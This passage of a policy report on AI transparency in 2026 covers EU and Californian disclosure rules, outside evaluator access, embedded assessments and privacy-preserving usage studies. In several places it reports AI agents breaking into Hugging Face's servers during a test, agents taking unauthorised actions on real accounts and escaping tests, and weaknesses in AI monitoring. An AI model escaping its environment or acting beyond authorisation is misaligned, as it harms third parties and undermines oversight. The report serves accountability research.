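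Events in 2026 give some support to the opposite view. The Commission wrote to companies that had not published a training-data summary, using its power to question them privately to enforce a duty to publish. The RubyGems case shows that regulators also benefit from public information. The AI Office had received no formal report of the incident, which became known because outside researchers published their findings.

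Regulators can also make developers' public statements more reliable. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An official who has read a company's confidential summary can tell more easily than a journalist when the company's public framework doesn't match it. This works only if officials compare the two and are willing to act on any mismatch.

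For most kinds of information, developers could divide the content between the two audiences:

| Subject | What the public could have | What only the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| A break-in by an AI agent | That it happened, who was affected and what the company changed | Full logs, and any security flaw that remains open |
| Tests of safeguards | Overall success rates | Prompts that defeated the safeguards |
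| Training data | Names of datasets and websites | Proportions and methods of filtering |
| Security of the weights | The general approach | Details of the defences and known gaps |

A developer is substituting confidential reporting for publication if it publishes nothing in the middle column because it has reported the right-hand column to a regulator. The law does little to prevent this unless it separately requires publication. Confidential reporting also leaves out people who have to act on the information themselves, such as a firm that screens job applicants.

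The better argument for confidential reports is that they give regulators facts that a company would never publish. If such reports also reduce public disclosure, their overall value depends on whether the regulator uses those facts. To do so, it must be able to tell whether they are correct.

### Can regulators check what they are told?

A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office has 145 staff in six teams. Of these, 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The August questions on copyright alone went to more than 30 companies, roughly one for each member of the compliance team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

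According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that most of the AI safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and Anthropic had offered that agency access to its Mythos model. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems sensible, because 38 people could study three or four developers closely but not thirty.

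Officials can check some claims with arithmetic, much as outsiders did with IBM's figures. Suppose a developer says that it trained a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk of 10<sup>25</sup>. The AI Office asks for records of the training run, which show 10,000 chips running for 60 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, the total would be:

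10,000 × 60 × 86,400 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is more than twice the amount the developer reported. There might be an innocent reason, such as chips that sat idle or ran other experiments. The AI Office, unlike a member of the public, could check by asking for the logs.

Test results are harder to check because they depend heavily on the method. The AI Office could repeat a test with its own access to the model, but by early December it had not announced an evaluation under its new powers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

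Regulators will find it hardest to verify that a developer has left nothing out. Evaluating a model won't show whether the company had an incident and didn't report it. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, but the answer depends on what the companies noticed and recorded. The threat of a fine for incomplete answers helps only if someone can discover what is missing, and that person is most likely to be an employee.

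The AI Office has had a whistleblower channel since November 2025. It is open to people with a professional connection to a developer, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language. According to PPC Land, it is the only one of the AI Office's three complaint routes that allows anonymity. Article 78's confidentiality rule also makes an exception where EU trade-secrets law permits disclosure, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

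EU law now protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, but it may do little for an engineer in San Francisco with an American employer. SB 53 is more useful to her, especially if her job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. It bars developers from punishing employees in such roles for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. An engineer on another team who saw a worrying log would be less protected. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The RAISE Act has no comparable protections of its own.

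### Models that developers keep for internal use

Many reporting duties begin when a developer releases a model, but developers also use unreleased models, for instance to write software or help with AI research. These models can still cause harm outside the company. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stated that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

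It is unclear how far the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". For AI systems, the same sentence also covers putting a system into service, which can include a company's own use. The Act's preamble says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

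Those two conditions give the Commission grounds to argue that the Act covers some unreleased models. If an internal model writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in the EU, the developer may struggle to argue that the model is inessential to the product. Andrš argues that companies can't assume the Act exempts their unreleased models.

Developers have a further defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption covers the two summer incidents, since both happened during tests. The Commission may disagree. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's guidelines partly support this, since they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. A developer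 that later sells the model could then be responsible for risks it ignored during development. The argument is much weaker for a model the developer never sells.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, by which the Act means planned trials of a system's intended purpose. Although the agent ended up inside another company's servers, OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a closed environment, so this limit on the exemption probably doesn't help the Commission much.

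SB 53 avoids most of these difficulties because it applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a sufficiently large model. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's controls. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

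Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it to write software for eight months and releases a weaker version in September. Under the EU's Code, the full safety report on the weaker version is due at release. California's officials would probably have received two summaries about the stronger model by then, but the public might learn only about the weaker one.

Developers write the Californian summaries themselves, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to test the model. The EU regulator can demand access as deep as an employee's but may lack authority over a model that is never sold. A rule that combined California's coverage with the EU's right of access would close much of the gap. Secrecy would be easier to justify for an unsold model than for almost any other, because it has no customers who need its documentation and its design may be the company's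 most valuable asset.

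## Access for outside researchers and evaluators

In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked OpenAI for logs of several security incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI sent written answers and pointed him to a blog post, a conference presentation and an outside investigation, but didn't release the logs. In a second letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. The answers may have been accurate, but without the logs Casar couldn't tell what OpenAI had left out.

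Outside evaluators can find weaknesses that even an honest developer hasn't noticed and so can't disclose. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, which Anthropic couldn't have mentioned in a system card or a report to a regulator.

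### What each kind of access reveals

Some outsiders see only a model's answers, while others see much of what the developer's own staff see. The examples in the table come from an imaginary study of a model that ranks job applicants.

| Access | What the researcher can use | What she could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The model's ordinary answers | Whether changing the name on a CV changes its score |
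| Queries with fewer restrictions and more output | Versions without safety filters, the model's written reasoning, the probabilities behind its answers | Whether the reasoning mentions the name, and differences too small to see in a few answers |
| Weights and internal states ("white-box") | The model's internal calculations, and the ability to alter them | Whether the model works out an applicant's age when the CV doesn't give it |
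| Background material ("outside-the-box") | Training records, internal test results, interviews with staff | Whether the developer already knew of the problem, and what it did about it |

Auditors of the leading models were relying mainly on queries when Casper and colleagues (2024) wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Queries cover only a tiny part of what people might ask a model, so they can miss a dangerous ability or a hidden fault. Auditors with white-box access can test a model harder, study how it reaches its answers and train it further to see what else it can do. Background material helps them decide where to look. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should state what access they had, because readers can't otherwise judge how much weight to give a clean result.

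*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least query access. The same query test works on models of any design, and it records what the model does.

Sometimes a researcher needs more output, not a view of the model's insides. Suppose a model says "yes, interview" to a CV 62 per cent of the time under one name and 55 per cent under another. If the researcher sends each version 200 times, the margin of error on the difference is:

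1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.096

That is nearly ten points, so she couldn't rule out chance as the cause of a seven-point gap. If the developer also showed her the probability the model gives to "yes", one query for each version would reveal the gap. This works only if the model answers without reasoning first.

With an open model, anyone can have white-box access without asking. With a closed model, only the developer can grant it.

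### Levels of access

"Structured access" means letting outsiders examine a model through a controlled interface, so they can see some of its internals without taking a copy. Toby Shevlane proposed the idea in 2022, and Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager applied it to outside research in 2023.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort such arrangements into three levels:

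| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, sometimes with written reasoning | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Probabilities, some internal states, further training on the evaluator's data | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests and how well its filters work | A significant jump in abilities |
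| AL3 | All internal states, and full access to the safety filters | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and the make-up of the training data | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define this in detail. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues match their access levels to the Code's references to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. This matching is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

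The Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. In that time, evaluators can find obvious problems but can seldom design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. But over a longer period, the developer may change the model before release, leaving evaluators with results for a version nobody will use.

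Access arrangements don't always fit one level. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers provided their most capable internal models, with the models' unedited reasoning, and a wide range of private information about how the developers used and monitored AI. This was roughly AL1 access to the models, with far more information than AL1 includes. Readers would learn more if evaluators separately reported their access to the models, the information they received and the time they had.

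The levels are also a poor guide to what other outsiders should get. The percentage of training data in each language counts as comprehensive information, yet IBM publishes such percentages for twelve languages. A scheme for studying dangerous abilities shouldn't determine whether a screening firm can learn how much of a model's training data is in Polish.

### Free use of models for research

Many studies only need to query a model, and the main obstacle is the cost of the queries. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give selected researchers free use of their models, and OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 of credit.

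That goes a long way in a study of CVs. If 5,000 matched pairs took 1,500 tokens per CV, at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the cost would be:

10,000 × 1,500 × ($5 ÷ 1,000,000) = $75

A study of AI agents, which can use millions of tokens on one task, would use up the credit much sooner. The developer also chooses who receives credit and can reject projects likely to embarrass the company. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that such programmes can't replace independent research, partly because they aren't independent of the companies' interests.

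### Safe harbour for good-faith research

Developers' terms of service often forbid the tests that would reveal a safety problem, because someone planning harm might send the same requests. A researcher who studies how a chatbot responds to people in crisis has to send it messages that its filters are designed to flag. The developer may suspend her account, and she may worry that it will sue her if she publishes.

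Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour with a legal and a technical part. Developers would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed published rules. They would also protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vet applicants or by offering a fair appeal.

A safe harbour can depend on what people do, such as reporting a flaw privately and harming nobody, so a criminal couldn't qualify just by claiming to be a researcher, as developers may fear. It also doesn't require the developer to turn off any filters. The account protection carries more risk than the promise not to sue because it might keep a malicious user online for longer, so there is good reason to have someone vet the applicants.

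Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators, but California's SB 53 doesn't protect outside researchers, who still depend on each company's promises. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated in November 2025, invites hackers "acting in good faith" to report security flaws and offers rewards through a bug bounty.

### Common channels for reporting flaws

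Researchers who find a flaw in one model may find it in several, and would then have to work out whom to tell at each company. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form, reporting programmes that cover more than security, and a shared service to pass each report to every affected developer.

Software security already has a similar system. Organisations around the world number newly found flaws in a public list called CVE, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to flaws that outsiders report in its products. Its policy covers technical weaknesses that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data, so it would not cover a model that marked down job applications from women.

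Some developers reward people for finding flaws in a model's behaviour as well as in its software. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI, but not Anthropic, the Index's point for disclosing an AI bug bounty.

Under the 2025 proposal, a researcher who found that four models scored certain surnames lower could send one report with her method and examples. The shared service would forward it to the four developers, and perhaps to the cloud platforms that sell the models. The screening firm might hear of the problem within days, without reading academic papers. A central store of flaw reports would attract attackers, so the service would need to hold back dangerous details until developers had fixed the problem. The surname finding is of little use to an attacker, so the researcher could publish it sooner.

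### Testing before release

Early access lets outsiders examine a model before the public can use it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups looked at the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked on testing with the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It also said outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch.

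Wan and colleagues found that only some developers let outsiders test their models before release. The Code of Practice calls for independent evaluators, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

Evaluators with early access don't usually see the developer's own results in full. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues mention that OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal ones. That is better than nothing, but METR had to take it on trust.

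Tests by outsiders can also go wrong. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar cites a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions involving real accounts and services during the institute's cybersecurity tests. Agents have also escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests, so these incidents are a weak reason to exclude outsiders, but they do give everyone who runs such tests a reason to use safer environments.

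### Remote tools and secure rooms

Evaluators who need to see more than a model's output can work remotely or on the developer's premises. The simplest remote tool is an interface that returns some of the model's internal calculations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer, can run a test without exposing the model to the evaluator. Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a statement about its data without showing the data. These tools are still inefficient for very large calculations, and enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

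Other industries often let outsiders examine confidential material in a locked room. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in secured offices at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on guarded computers, take no copies and leave a record of each visit.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues want AI developers to host "embedded assessments", in which evaluators normally work in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic. It said one of the flaws it found was very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, which supports the case for working inside the company. But the assessment involved one METR employee for three weeks and covered only some of the monitoring systems.

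After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Being there made it easier to ask how OpenAI had assembled its records and to request fuller ones. But the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

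In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations:

| Organisation | What it will study | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
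| Goodfire | The internal calculations of models in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one type of training, and later its monitoring | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

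OpenAI's pilot gives outside evaluators less access than Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's willingness to act without being forced to, but he also concludes that the programme doesn't meet the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

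Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The public will therefore learn least about the type of model most involved in the Hugging Face break-in. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

### Secrets, misuse and staff time

Outside access can expose developers' secrets. The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can reveal details of its design, and deeper access could in the worst case help someone copy the model. Evaluators who visit several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

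A developer can reduce the risk of theft with physical controls, such as supplying the computers, logging what evaluators open and checking what they take out. It can protect know-how by making evaluators wait before they join a competitor, much as senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that evaluators under such rules could be less of a risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

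Model versions without safety filters create a risk of misuse, since a dishonest evaluator could ask one for help with a cyberattack. Vetting, supervision and accounts that expire would limit this risk. Few people need these versions. A researcher who studies CVs, for example, can use the public one.

Embedded assessments take up the time of security staff, lawyers and engineers. Standard contracts would help, as would making one employee responsible for dealing with evaluators. The burden looks modest compared with that of a serious incident. OpenAI acknowledged that the Hugging Face break-in had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Finding enough evaluators will probably be harder, because few organisations are qualified and each evaluator embedded with a developer has less time for other tests.

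A developer may also fear that a court will make it hand over an evaluator's report. This happened to the American bank Capital One, which was ordered to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, companies that refuse them avoid this risk, which gives them an advantage over companies that agree. Making assessments compulsory for all large developers would remove that advantage.

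Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest, as a safeguard, that a contract might let the developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This could do more harm than good, because if developers withdrew whenever the findings were bad, the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is. Announcing each assessment at the start, as Transluce did, would at least let readers notice when a report did not appear.

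### Evaluators who depend on the companies they assess

An evaluator that offends a developer may not be invited back. Under the Transluce agreement, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's published principles for assessors also call for time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but less so for a finding that the company's tests are poor, because attackers can't easily exploit that finding.

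Refusing payment, as Transluce has done, removes only one source of pressure on an evaluator. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes several earlier projects with OpenAI, which gave Apollo's staff useful experience but also a relationship to protect. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

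Evaluators have negotiated some protection for their reporting. Transluce keeps editorial control and will publish a list of the access it requested, noting whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI can't remove evidence from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Readers will know where the gaps are, but they still won't have the missing evidence.

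In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo had earlier warned that such assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions. A developer that can choose, limit and end an assessment controls the evaluators' access and most of their resources. But the European Commission can appoint its own experts to test a model whether or not the developer agrees. The Illinois law gives auditors a legal role, though the developer still chooses them.

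### The dispute over communication with METR

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot by talking to its staff, so they also need employees to feel free to talk. In October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

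According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune but gave no details and didn't link the dismissals to METR.

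Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still making its internal rules during it. They write that Korbak made every effort to follow the rules that existed.

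The other two describe different circumstances. Wang was told she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her access to the account for recruiting and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

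Outsiders can't decide between these accounts. OpenAI hasn't published a specific allegation that anyone could check, and Korbak has no written statement of the reason. Even by the researchers' own account, OpenAI told only one of them that METR was the reason. The company may have had good grounds that it can't reveal without exposing more confidential information, but it is asking people to accept its description without evidence.

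The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. METR is among the four organisations chosen in November, so that hasn't happened. They also worried that colleagues would become afraid to speak, which is harder to test from outside. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would help whether or not Korbak broke a rule.

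Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks and may make employees more willing to talk. But if an engineer warns Apollo about an undocumented problem, OpenAI can keep the warning out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then tell readers only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

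## What deployers report back and tell users

A developer can test how a model ranks thousands of CVs before release, but only an employer finds out whether the top-ranked applicants are good at the job. Deployers therefore need to report back to developers as well as receive information from them. Developers need these reports to correct their models, and researchers and lawmakers need them to learn how the models affect people.

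### Who holds the logs, the complaints and the outcomes

The firm that screens job applicants rents its model through a cloud platform. It could also buy directly from the developer, or download an open model and run it on its own machines. Its choice decides who can see some of the records:

| Record | Bought from the developer | Rented through a cloud platform | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
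| CVs sent to the model, and its replies | Developer (for as long as the contract allows) and firm | Cloud platform (on the same condition) and firm | Firm |
| Applicants' complaints | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| Hires, and how well they did | Employer | Employer | Employer |

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, an earlier Partnership on AI report by Pratt and Tanjaya, gives two examples of how the way a model is released affects what its developer can see. OpenAI offered GPT-4 through its own interface, so it could see a good deal about how customers used the model and react at once to a problem. Meta could see very little of how Llama 3 was used after releasing it through Hugging Face.

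But only the first row of the table depends on the route. A developer with complete logs would see a CV, a job description and a score of 41, but not whether the score was fair. The employer knows more, though it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. It might be pleased with its hires and conclude that the tool works, even if the tool was screening out better applicants. To check, it would have to interview some low-ranked applicants chosen at random.

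Complaints are most useful when somebody collects them. If 300 employers use the tool and each receives one complaint a year that it misread a foreign qualification, each employer sees only an isolated grievance. The screening firm would see a pattern if the employers passed the complaints on, and the developer might see the same fault in other companies' products. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest a similar division of work, in which companies that run applications collect usage information and model developers combine and publish it. They found no agreement on who is responsible for what, which often leads to "finger-pointing".

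### Counting uses without publishing conversations

Developers that run their own services hold millions of conversations, many of them private. Anthropic uses a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, to study its users' conversations. The company has compared the tool to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries of this kind, describes four stages in producing them. A language model first notes the main features of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups conversations with similar content. Next, a model reads a random sample of the notes from each group, along with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence summary for the group. Finally, another model grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 (contains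 names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (contains only general details).

If a recruiter pasted a CV into Claude and asked whether the applicant suited a warehouse job, Anthropic's analysis might first summarise the conversation as "assessing a job applicant". Anthropic might then publish a group called "Evaluating candidates against job descriptions", with its share of all conversations. Anthropic drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, since a summary of three people's conversations could identify one of them.

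Totals can still reveal something that the minimum was meant to hide. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent medium:

100 − 70 − 29 = 1 conversation with high frustration

Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy harm unless it helps someone learn about an identifiable person or organisation.

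These protections are sensible, but they are rules of thumb. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that they give no formal guarantee of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one contribution can affect what is published. In its simplest form, the limit is:

probability of a result with the recruiter's conversation ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × probability of the same result without it

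The same bound must hold with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.1, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.105, so including her conversation can make any published result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. An observer could conclude almost nothing about whether her conversation was in the data.

A common way to do this is to add random noise to each count. With ε at 0.1, a standard method changes a count by ten on average, which hardly affects a count of 4,000 conversations but can exceed a count of eight. The guarantee also weakens for heavy users if it covers only single conversations. For a recruiter with 50 conversations, the factor could rise to e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, which is almost no protection.

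*Urania* (2025) describes a system with a formal privacy guarantee. It groups conversations, adds noise to the counts and writes summaries using only keywords that many conversations share. The summaries are less detailed than those from Anthropic's method, but the privacy protection doesn't depend on a language model detecting every name.

Anthropic tested its protections by asking a laboratory at Imperial College London to attack them. It gave the team two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credit and the results it planned to publish. The team couldn't identify any user, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the summary had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially as a result. The test covered an outsider working from published data and did not examine how Anthropic's own staff handle conversations.

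### Three outside studies of Claude

The results the Imperial team examined came from a pilot with outside researchers, described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the evaluator METR, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They wrote questions such as "what task is the user working on?", Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only the grouped answers.

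The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude a consequential task, one that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. Consequential tasks presumably include evaluating a job applicant, so their frequency gives some idea of how much may depend on a model's answers.

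In the Oxford group's early results, people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer, but the results don't show which caused which. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. These results rely on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. METR checked the estimates against known times from an earlier study.

The pilot left out much business use because it covered only conversations from people on free or individual paid plans, not from Team or Enterprise accounts or from companies that build Claude into their own software. METR's sample was narrower still because it included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

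Anthropic's regular studies cover some of the missing traffic. In September 2025 it published its first analysis of business customers' requests, which covered a large fraction of those made through its own programming interface. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) also covers that interface, but only requests that customers send directly to Anthropic. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, which discusses the March edition, this traffic is separate from requests made through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex. If the screening firm were using Claude through either service, its requests would appear in neither the pilot nor the Economic Index.

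The June report is detailed within its limits. Anthropic now samples conversations every day instead of for one week per report. Personal use of its chat and Cowork products rises from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. What people most often get is an explanation, at 17 per cent. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), published in November, examines 207,000 research sessions in similar detail. Both studies show much more about what people ask for than about what happens to them afterwards.

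To study the effects of using Claude, Anthropic linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Those who handed over more whole tasks were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects. But the respondents aren't typical workers. About 30 per cent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American employees, and only 12 per cent were women. A survey of Claude users also misses people whom someone else used Claude to assess.

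Anthropic kept considerable control over the pilot. It chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and made the final decision on which results to share. It withheld or altered less than 5 per cent of the categories in each study, but it also removed one of Oxford's questions because bad wording had probably produced misleading answers. However, its agreements let the researchers publish unwelcome findings, and it released the results they had received so that others could analyse them.

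Researchers can also get usage data without asking a developer. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* draws on ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to December 2025, shared by 5,000 Americans on a survey panel. OpenAI couldn't choose the questions, but researchers can learn little about business software from a panel of volunteers. The panel also included only people who used ChatGPT in 2026, so anyone who stopped using it before then is missing from the data for earlier years.

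### Why usage studies are bad at counting harm

The methods that protect privacy also tend to remove rare events. Suppose a harmful exchange happens once in every 10,000 conversations. A sample the size of the pilot's would contain about 25:

250,000 ÷ 10,000 = 25 conversations

If the minimum group size were 50, those conversations would never appear as their own group. On a service with ten million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 1,000 harmful exchanges daily. Anthropic intends to raise the minimum, which would hide larger groups of conversations.

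Automatic sorting can also report problems that didn't occur. If a researcher asks Claude what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even when nothing went wrong. Anthropic advises outside researchers to include a "nothing notable" option and strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from questions without one. It also warns that the summaries sometimes reflect the worst interpretation of a conversation, partly because the instructions slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

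Researchers normally catch such mistakes by reading some of the original conversations, but here they can't. The three groups practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where they could check Claude's answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than real Claude traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude traffic. The same study could therefore exaggerate trivial problems and miss serious ones.

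A developer could measure serious harm more accurately by searching all its traffic for one specific problem, having trained staff check a sample under strict controls, and publishing only the rate and the margin of error. A few staff would read some conversations, so this would need a stronger justification than general curiosity about how people use AI.

### Thirteen organisations and four practices

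The most recent broad review of this kind of reporting comes from the Partnership on AI, which technology companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft helped to found in 2016. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the 13 organisations covered, including those three, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, IBM, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The reviewers read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, and judged progress from 2025 to 2026 on four practices, which they divided into 19 activities.

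| Practice | Progress by the leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on usage | Significant | "Limited" in one table, "Moderate" in another |
| Support and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and breaches of policy | Moderate | Limited |
| Share users' feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The Partnership's summary page gives the first row two conflicting ratings, "Moderate" and "Limited". "Limited" better fits the written finding that the field outside the leading organisations often lags in sharing information, but that finding doesn't settle which rating is right. The ratings measure progress rather than how much an organisation publishes.

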